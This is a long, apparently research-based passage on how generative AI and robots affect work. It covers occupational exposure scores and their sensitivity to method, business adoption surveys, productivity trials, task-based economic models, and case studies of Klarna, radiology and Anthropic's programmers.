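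Mouchel and colleagues divided US workers into fifths by pay. Under Eloundou's ratings, average exposure was 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth and 0.50 for the highest-paid. On their own main index, which is partly fitted to records of Claude use, the figures were 0.09 and 0.42. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths rose from 2.8 to 4.9, partly because Claude's users tend to have well-paid jobs.

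Poorer countries are less exposed because they have fewer office jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) cites estimates from the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that 26 to 38 percent of jobs in Latin America are exposed to generative AI, but only 2 to 5 percent are at serious risk of automation. Women, educated workers and people in formal jobs are more exposed there too. Lower exposure shields informal workers, who have no labour protections, from displacement but also excludes them from the productivity gains.

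National averages are a poor guide to AI exposure in countries that export office services, such as India and the Philippines. Their national scores are modest because most people work on farms, in shops or on building sites, but their export industries consist largely of call centres, back offices and software firms, whose occupations top the exposure rankings. The gains from automation would also go abroad. If an American retailer automates the customer service it used to buy from Manila, Filipino workers lose the wages, while the retailer and its American customers keep the savings and spend most of them at home.

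### How much the answer depends on the method

Eloundou's half credit for tasks that need additional software is a convention, and it greatly affects the results. Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 under different credits. The table shows their results alongside the hand-scored paralegal example. The last column uses the average of the seven models' ratings, without fitting to Claude's records.

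| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Paralegal, scored by hand | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, newer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 0.83 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Under the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers ranges from about 5 million to 74 million, depending on the weight given to tasks that need extra software. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. The case for a low weight weakens as companies build the missing software. Estimates from the newer ratings vary less with the weight because the models put 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the class that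 needs extra software, compared with 41 percent in 2023.

Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yin and colleagues gave Eloundou's exact instructions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. They differed least, and so are most dependable, for jobs that are purely one or the other, where exposure is already fairly obvious.

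Scores built by different methods often disagree about which occupations are exposed. Frank and colleagues (2025) compared a decade of exposure measures and found them weakly correlated, with some pairs negatively correlated. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a score from 2013 describes different technology from one made for language models. Frey and Osborne's well-known estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation is based on the older kind of score.

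Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. They also compared their survey with task measures based on chat records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four measures had a correlation above 0.4. The software that sorts chats into tasks usually has no information about the user's job. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. That category includes both a lawyer polishing a brief and a scientist polishing an article. This makes observed exposure less reliable, because it depends on the same kind of sorting.

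Estimates of which occupations are most exposed to AI depend less on method than estimates of how many workers are exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the order of occupations barely changed when they varied the settings of their measure. Mouchel and colleagues' main index ranks occupations much as Eloundou's ratings do, with a correlation of 0.92 when tasks that AI can speed up only with additional software get half credit, though this falls to 0.54 when only tasks that AI alone can speed up count. It is reasonable to trust that programmers and customer service staff are more exposed than cooks, but any estimate of the number of exposed workers should be given with its assumptions.

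None of the three scores includes cost. Sartor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of visual tasks, such as inspecting products. AI could do these tasks, but only a minority would have been worth automating at the prices of the time.

The scores also leave out working conditions. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared two exposure measures with 21 ratings of hazards, dirt, repetition and lack of control across 754 US occupations. More exposed occupations had better conditions on average. The link shrank after controlling for physical demands, education and pay, and for Eloundou's ratings it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The jobs most exposed to language models tend to be comfortable because they are desk jobs. Yu adds that a tool can shorten a task without making the workplace quieter or safer, so a high score for an unpleasant job wouldn't mean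 better conditions for the worker.

### Robots reach different jobs

The workers most exposed to robots are largely those least exposed to language models. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines robots as autonomous machines that sense and act. It finds that today's robots can perform about three-quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34 percent of all US working hours, though mostly in limited settings such as a factory line designed around them. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not. The exposed workers are more often men and tend to have less education and lower pay.

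Sartor and colleagues reach a similar result by applying the ability-based method to what robots might do if current research succeeds. Pile-driver operators rank first, and truck drivers, loggers and sewing machine operators are near the top. Telemarketers rank near the bottom because they need hardly any physical abilities, though their work is mostly conversation, which language models handle well. Airline pilots, whom Korinek and colleagues leave out of their count of cognitive workers, rank 14th of 774 occupations.

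Price limits the use of robots far more than ability does. Anthropic estimates that robots cost less than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. The Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) gives the assumed rate as about 3 percent a year, which would make robots roughly 70 percent cheaper after four decades. In its welding example, a robot can make the weld, but automating the rest of the job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as a person.

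A 40-year forecast is fragile because one cheap general-purpose robot could break the price trend. But for now, the difference in cost is a strong reason to expect AI to change offices before building sites. Robots and language models together could do or speed up about 80 percent of US work, measured by time. The remaining fifth either depends heavily on dealing with people or needs physical skills that today's robots lack.

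## What decides how fast employers hand work to AI?

Language models are far cheaper to install than robots, but employers use them for much less work than the models could do. Economists call the share of feasible work for which people use AI its diffusion. A better model can immediately increase the amount of feasible work, but diffusion depends on costs, law, company records and habits, which change more slowly.

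### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on this survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms use AI more.

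About a quarter of US firms used AI by autumn 2026. The share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census Bureau figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. The bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of businesses were unsure whether they used it after the change. That share had risen, though nobody has shown that the new wording was the cause.

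An earlier change of wording had a much larger effect. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. About 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and around 30 percent said yes by February 2026 and 40.7 percent by October. Most of the increase in a chart that joined the two series would come from the change of question.

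European countries report higher figures. In Germany, 37 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26 percent a year earlier (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Finland, the share rose 17 percentage points in a year to 55 percent (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). In Britain, it doubled from 16 to 32 percent (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). The share for the European Union as a whole was 20 percent in 2025, with Denmark at 42 percent and Romania at 5.2 percent (The Brussels Times, *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*).

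The gap between the German and American figures is weak evidence that German firms are far ahead, because the surveys ask different questions. European statisticians go through a list of technologies, such as software that analyses text, which may remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget, while the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks. These differences probably explain more of the gap than the smallest firms' absence from the German figure. That absence explains little, since US firms with 10 to 49 employees were at only 22 to 24 percent.

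### Why firm counts overstate the work done with AI

Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees and 200 of them use AI for an hour a day. Surveys that count firms would record the bank as one firm that uses AI, and figures weighted by employment would record 10,000 workers at a firm that uses AI. Yet its staff use AI for only 1,000 of the 400,000 hours they work each week, or 0.25%.

This is one reason why estimates of AI adoption from the same season differ so much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18 percent of firms with a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. A third survey, from the Atlanta Fed, gave about 78 percent. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Atlanta Fed survey weights firms by headcount, so when one executive answers yes, the firm's whole workforce is counted.

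Even people who run companies spend little time using AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. About nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

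The Census data show a similar pattern. Of the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent use it only to augment tasks. Of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent have replaced only a small number. These figures are rough, because only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted responded.

Counting the firms that use AI can also miss some use. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function, so some staff had started before their employer did. Hours of use are an imperfect measure too, since an employee can set an AI agent to work in a minute and leave it running all afternoon. Korinek and colleagues' starting assumption that AI handled 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026 could therefore be too high or too low, but it is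 a better guide to how much work AI does than a count of firms.

### What holds employers back

The cost of running a model is rarely the main obstacle to automating well-paid work. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that models completed its GDPval tasks at about one-hundredth of the cost of professionals, counting only computing charges. Agents cost more because they reread their files and notes at each step. Claude Opus 4.5 launched in November 2025 at $5 per million tokens read (a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word). An agent that took 200 steps and read 100,000 tokens at each would read 20 million tokens, which costs $100 at the full price and $10 at the discount for repeated text. Both are well below the $400 cost of a day's work at $50 an hour, but the full price is about three times the daily wage of a call-centre worker who earns $4 an hour. Running costs therefore limit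 automation most in low-paid work and poor countries.

Reviewing AI's output often takes more work than producing it. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The models have improved a great deal since. Spotify has announced that most of its developers now review AI-written code and no longer need to write their own (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026, *Rethinking Automation Risk*). As writing becomes faster, a company's output comes to depend on how much its reviewers can read, or how much it is willing to release unread.

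An AI system also needs access to the company's records, and many companies don't keep them in a form it can use. In Finland, where adoption is unusually high, 59 percent of enterprises have a system for managing customer relationships and 63 percent have one that links orders, stock and accounts. Companies without these systems presumably rely on spreadsheets, inboxes and memory. Someone also has to decide what the AI may read and change. Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) shows that 55 percent of enterprises used AI but only 27 percent had documented guidance or practices for it.

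Employers remain liable for what the AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2023 a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Licensing rules can also exclude AI from some work. Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy in August 2025, though therapists may use them for administration.

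Such rules seem to restrict which tasks firms give to AI more than whether they use it at all. Health care and social assistance is among the most regulated sectors, yet 27.6 percent of its businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly above the national rate. A clinic can use AI for billing and appointment letters without using it to diagnose patients.

Reorganising work takes longer than buying software. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found that ordinary companies often changed little about how they organised work, even when individual employees became more productive. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on training, new workflows and equipment were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it. Once Bonney and colleagues controlled for those two factors, they found no significant link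 between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts. This is only a correlation, and firms that already planned to shrink may have invested more in AI. The pattern does fit the view that firms displace workers by redesigning processes, and seldom by giving employees chatbots.

Staff can slow the adoption of AI, most effectively where they have a union. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring screenwriters to use AI. Elsewhere there is less sign of resistance, and some workers even use AI before their firms do. This may be partly because workers don't expect to lose from AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' surveys, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 percent. Staff may become less cooperative if they come to share the executives' view.

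Customers object more openly. In a survey of 5,728 customers that the research firm Gartner published in 2024, 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. That is a stated preference, and many of them may accept a chatbot that solves their problem quickly.

### Klarna's partial reversal

The Swedish payments company Klarna tested how far customers would accept AI customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in the assistant's first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna had also stopped most hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that it had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, on flexible remote contracts, so that customers could always reach a person.

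Klarna did not go back to its old staffing, although newspapers often describe the case as failed automation. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the rehiring. Its workforce had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mainly because it did not replace people who left. There was a limit to the share of conversations Klarna wanted AI to handle, but the number AI handled kept growing. These are Klarna's own figures, and it went public in 2025, so it had a motive to present its use of AI favourably.

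### What trials of productivity have found

Experiments show how much AI can help workers who have it. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed in September 2025, productivity rose by about 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and by 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, where people do their normal jobs. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

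The early trials tested models that are very weak by today's standards. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers whose employer introduced an AI tool in stages in 2020 and 2021. The tool suggested replies and was based on a predecessor of ChatGPT. With it, workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained about twice as much, and the best gained little. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave half of 453 professionals access to ChatGPT for short writing tasks. Those with access took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work 18 percent better.

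Some early trials also found harm. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants in 2023. Consultants with access to the model finished 12 percent more tasks, 25 percent faster and with better results, when the tasks suited it. But they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer on a problem the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes such results as exceptions, since most studies find gains.

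Software has the largest trials of AI's effect on productivity and the clearest disagreement among results. In experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture, a randomly chosen group given an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks than the rest. METR's trial in early 2025 was much smaller but followed the work more closely. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20 percent faster, so surveys in which people estimate their own gains from AI deserve little trust.

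METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers had started to use agents that edit and test code on their own. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR believed the true gain was larger because many developers held back tasks from the trial that they did not want to do without AI, a problem that makes such trials harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

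Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago (2025) avoided that problem by using records from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. After Cursor made its agent the default, companies already using the editor merged 39 percent more code changes than comparable companies without it. Sarkar did not assign the agent at random, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful software. Both agent studies predate the models of late 2026, which can complete much longer tasks, so gains today are probably larger, at least in programming.

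A large gain on some tasks can be a small gain for the firm. If AI cuts the time a worker spends on certain tasks by 25 percent, and those tasks fill a fifth of a 40-hour week, it saves the worker two hours, or 5 percent of the week. The firm benefits only if the worker does something useful with those two hours or if the office can run with fewer people. This arithmetic helps explain how trials can find gains of 15 percent or more while executives see almost none.

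### Electric motors and the old factory

The electrification of factories is the standard example of such a delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

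Factories gained little from electricity at first because they used it in buildings designed for steam. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Owners therefore packed machines close to the shaft, often over several storeys, and placed those that needed the most power nearest the engine. Many early adopters replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

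The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order in which materials moved, in single-storey buildings with better light, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. David calculated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Few owners would tear down a sound building to rearrange its machines, so much of the change had to wait for new factories.

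AI agents may not require such a long wait. An agent can read the same inbox and fill in the same forms as the employee it assists, so employers don't have to rebuild the office. Cursor's customers got their extra output from a change to software they already had. Agents can also do part of the redesign themselves, for example by writing the programs that connect two old databases.

But the old process limits what an employer gains from an agent that fits into it. Suppose a loan application passes through four employees, each of whom spends an hour on it after it has waited a day in their queue. If AI does each hour's work in a minute but the queues stay, the customer still waits four days. To shorten the wait, the bank must combine the four steps and decide who answers for the result, which may mean changing its controls and persuading its regulator. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*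 (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European federation of chambers of commerce, found that firms' AI use was associated with higher labour productivity. Its foreword lists organisational change among the conditions for measurable gains.

The delay should still be shorter than electrification's four decades, because firms replace software and job descriptions more often than buildings. New firms may shorten it further by organising their work around agents from the start, and could take customers from established companies that change slowly. Software companies are best placed to organise this way because their work is already digital. Banks, hospitals and insurers will probably take longer because they have more old systems to connect and more rules to satisfy.

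## What happens to a job when AI takes over some of its tasks?

A bank that uses AI agents to process loan applications could dismiss some of the employees who used to do that work, make more loans with the same staff, or move people to work that the bank did not do before. Economists have a standard model of how these responses add up across an industry. Newer theories deal with the individual job and how much its remaining tasks are worth after some have been automated.

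### Displacement, demand and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, sets out the standard model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers demand for workers (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, so customers buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else, which raises demand for workers in the tasks that machines have not taken over (the productivity effect). Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, such as maintaining websites, a job that did not exist in 1985. Economists call this the reinstatement effect.

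The productivity effect is only as large as the cost saving, so it is tiny when AI reviews a contract for $75 and a paralegal would have done it for $80. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that replace workers but save so little "so-so technologies".

There are no statistics on the number of tasks, so the two economists inferred these effects from pay. An industry's wage bill equals its value added multiplied by the labour share. When the labour share fell more than changes in wages and machine prices could explain, they concluded that machines had taken over tasks. When it rose more than those changes could explain, they concluded that new tasks had appeared. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand by about 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only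 0.35 percent, a net loss of about 10 percent over the thirty years.

The method assumes that over any five years an industry either automated tasks or created new ones, but not both. If an industry did a lot of both, the method would record only the net change. The separate figures for automation and task creation are therefore probably too low, and the difference between them is more reliable.

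Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, measured new work more directly. Census Bureau staff classify the job descriptions people write on their forms using an index of about 30,000 titles, and they add new titles as they appear. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The researchers compared editions of the index and estimated that most Americans now work in job specialties introduced after 1940. But a new title often marks an old activity, such as nail care, that has grown large enough to become a trade, so the estimate doesn't mean that most of today's work is unlike anything people did in 1940.

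The researchers also compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. Inventions that improved what an occupation produced led to new job titles and more employment in it, while inventions that performed an occupation's tasks led to fewer jobs and no new titles. New work therefore depends on the first kind of invention and doesn't automatically follow from automation. It also depends on demand, since new titles appeared more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports.

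Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since 1980 it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Language models are strongest at professional work, so the largest recent source of new work is exposed to AI. A new office task helps workers only while they do it better or more cheaply than AI, and an AI agent can start on a new procedure as soon as someone writes it down. On the other hand, nobody in 1940 could have listed the job titles of 2018, so people's inability to name future work today is only weak evidence that it won't appear. In each of their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume a number of new tasks per automated task rather than trying to predict it.

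### How much more would customers have to buy?

Lower prices can save jobs in the automated occupation itself if customers respond strongly enough. The price elasticity of demand measures this response: it is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 30 percent, wages stay the same, the AI costs almost nothing, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. If labour is the only cost, the price falls to 0.7 of its old level. With an elasticity of ε, sales grow by a factor of 0.7^(−ε), and each sale needs 0.7 times as much labour, so

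employment after ÷ employment before = 0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1−ε)

Most firms also pay for rent, equipment and supplies. If labour is 60 percent of the cost, the same cut in labour lowers the price by only 18 percent, and the ratio becomes 0.7 × 0.82^(−ε).

| Price elasticity | Change in jobs if labour is the whole cost | Change in jobs if labour is 60 percent of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −23% |
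| 1 | 0 | −15% |
| 1.8 | +33% | 0 |
| 2 | +43% | +4% |

The break-even elasticity in the last column is ln 0.7 ÷ ln 0.82, or about 1.8. It would be higher if firms kept some of the saving as profit. If they kept half, the price would fall by 9 percent and the break-even elasticity would be about 3.8. Deeper automation also raises it, because rent and equipment don't get cheaper. If AI cut labour by 90 percent, the price would fall by 54 percent and the break-even elasticity would be about 3.

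Demand for some cognitive work, such as reviewing leases or preparing annual accounts, is much less responsive than that. Demand for custom software is more likely to be that responsive, since many small firms have never been able to afford any.

Most bank tellers' jobs in the United States survived the arrival of cash machines for a while. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, largely because machines had taken over some of their work. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities, helped by looser rules on where they could open branches. By these figures, the number of urban tellers fell only about 7 percent, because the extra branches made up for most of the loss. After about 2010, customers moved to banking on their phones, branches closed, and the number of tellers fell by more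 than a third.

### Automating the easy tasks or the expert ones

The demand calculation treats every hour of a job the same. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks machines take over. In their model, employers can't split a job's tasks among workers, so whoever holds the job must be able to do every task that machines don't. People with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse. If software takes over a job's easy tasks, the remaining work is more demanding, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

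Their main example is two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Computers took over much of that work, leaving the clerks with problems that needed knowledge of accounting. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting, weighing and shelving. Pay below is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

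| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Bookkeeping clerks, pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

If hours per worker did not change, bookkeeping clerks as a group earned only about 5 percent less in 2018 than in 1980, but there were a third fewer of them. The average wage does not reflect this drop in employment because it leaves out people who are no longer in the occupation.

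Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 occupations, using official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong mostly to one field. Occupations whose remaining tasks had become more expert tended to have higher pay and fewer workers, and the reverse held where expertise had fallen. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment falling in occupations that lost tasks and rising in those that gained them.

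There are other possible explanations for what happened to the clerks. Businesses may have needed no more bookkeeping once it became cheap. Autor and Thompson accept this as plausible, although their model rules it out by assuming an elasticity above one. Online shopping must also have created many jobs for inventory clerks. But higher demand alone should have raised inventory clerks' pay, and their pay fell, so the expertise theory explains their case better.

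The same task can require expertise in one job and be easy in another. Reviewing contracts is among the harder things a paralegal does, but it is routine for an experienced lawyer. If AI takes it over, the theory predicts that lawyers' pay will rise and paralegals' pay will fall, while the paralegal's job becomes open to people with less training. That prediction holds only if law firms keep employing paralegals to do the remaining work.

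### When tasks depend on one another

Exposure scores add up tasks as if each were separate. In many jobs, though, one badly done task spoils the rest of the work. Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between essential tasks.

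Suppose a worker has four such tasks and spends ten hours a week on each. Each task is done at a quality of 1, and the value of the week's work is the four qualities multiplied together. AI then takes over one task at quality 1, and the worker divides the freed time equally among the other three, spending 13.3 hours on each. If quality rises in proportion to time, the value of the week's work increases from 1 to (4/3)³, or about 2.37. If we only counted tasks, we would conclude that the worker had lost a quarter of the job.

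The figure of 2.37 is generous, because doubling the time spent on a negotiation rarely doubles its quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the value becomes 1.54. The value also depends on how well the AI does its task, and falls from 2.37 to 1.19 if the AI works at quality 0.5. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement where tasks depend on each other in this way, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation. The effect disappears once AI can do the last essential task too.

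Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on a similar idea in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when the remaining 10 percent becomes a better job and when it is just a smaller one. A lawyer whose cases take a tenth of the time can fill the same week only by handling ten times as many or putting far more care into each, and clients must want the extra work and pay for it.

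People may keep part of a task simply because that is cheaper than automating all of it. Each further gain in an AI system's accuracy takes more data and computing than the last. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models this for image-recognition tasks and finds that going from partial to full automation can cost far more than partial automation itself. The cheapest choice is then often to automate most of the task and leave the rest to a person. Because the remaining part is usually small, this would keep few people employed.

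The time AI saves also depends on the order of tasks, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Suppose AI can do three of the six steps in preparing a report, and a person spends 20 minutes on each check of its work. If the three steps are consecutive, one check may be enough. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, checking takes an hour. AI can therefore save very different amounts of time in two jobs with equal exposure scores.

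Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the outcome depends on how hard it is to separate the tasks. Where a task is easy to separate, as typing is from translating, AI takes it over and the worker's job becomes narrower. Where the tasks are hard to separate, as a therapist's judgement about what to say next is from the conversation, the worker keeps the whole job and uses AI within it.

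When AI takes over some tasks, a senior job may expand and replace the junior job below it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that running a machine can become part of a senior person's job if it requires that person's knowledge of the case. A lawyer who knows what the client is worried about might run the contract software, and the firm would no longer need the paralegal who used to review contracts. The paralegal's job would disappear, whereas Autor and Thompson predict that it would survive with lower pay. Direct evidence of how AI regroups tasks in real projects is still scarce, as *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes, so these theories are not yet well tested.

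### Radiologists, ten years after the forecast

Radiologists interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, and demand for them was still growing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

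One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A study of three Canadian hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent much of the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all the reading in those hospitals, the radiologists would still have had nearly two-thirds of their work.

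In practice AI took over much less. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes tools that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft an interpretation. The radiologist has to check what the tools find. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection tools can slow the work down because someone must sort the true findings from the false ones.

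The demand calculation fits radiology badly. Doctors decide how many scans a patient needs, and insurers usually pay a set fee, so a cheaper reading does not mean a cheaper scan. The number of scans has grown for other reasons, such as an ageing population. Imaging Technology News reported in November 2026 that the data company MedScout had found that a shortage of radiologists leads hospitals to buy AI to handle more scans rather than replace radiologists. MedScout also found that the tools that spread are those insurers pay for. If scan numbers stopped growing, the same tools could reduce hiring.

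Reading scans faster also leaves other bottlenecks. Hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area are short 600 imaging technicians, the people who position patients and run the scanners (O'Donnell and Jones, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, 2026). This shortage limits how many more scans a hospital can sell, however quickly AI reads them. It isn't evidence of whether AI can read scans, although people often cite the two together.

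Autor and Thompson's theory predicts high pay when software takes the easier tasks, though a shortage of workers would raise pay even without AI. Radiology also exposes a weakness in the theory, which assumes that nobody needs the expertise for a task once a machine does it. Wu argues that radiologists can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. As long as that is true, automating the expert reading of scans would not open the job to people with less training.

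Hinton's timing was wrong, but these ten years do not show whether AI could eventually replace radiologists. Hospitals mostly bought tools that look for particular findings, and a doctor remained responsible for the report. Radiologists' jobs would be at greater risk if one system could read whole scans reliably and regulators let it sign the report.

### Software developers and the 90 percent

AI has gone much further in programming. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers write less of the code line by line, and increasingly they tell Claude what to build, then review the result.

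If Anthropic had needed only as much code as in 2024, one engineer could have replaced 45, but the company has given no sign of wanting that. In October 2025, Amodei said that Claude was writing 90 percent of the code in most of Anthropic's teams, and that the company needed as many engineers as before, or possibly more. A month earlier, it had announced plans to triple its workforce outside the United States. These are statements of intent, not counts of engineers, and they come from a company that sells AI for writing code. Anthropic's sales were also growing very quickly, so it could find work for engineers that a company with steady sales might not have.

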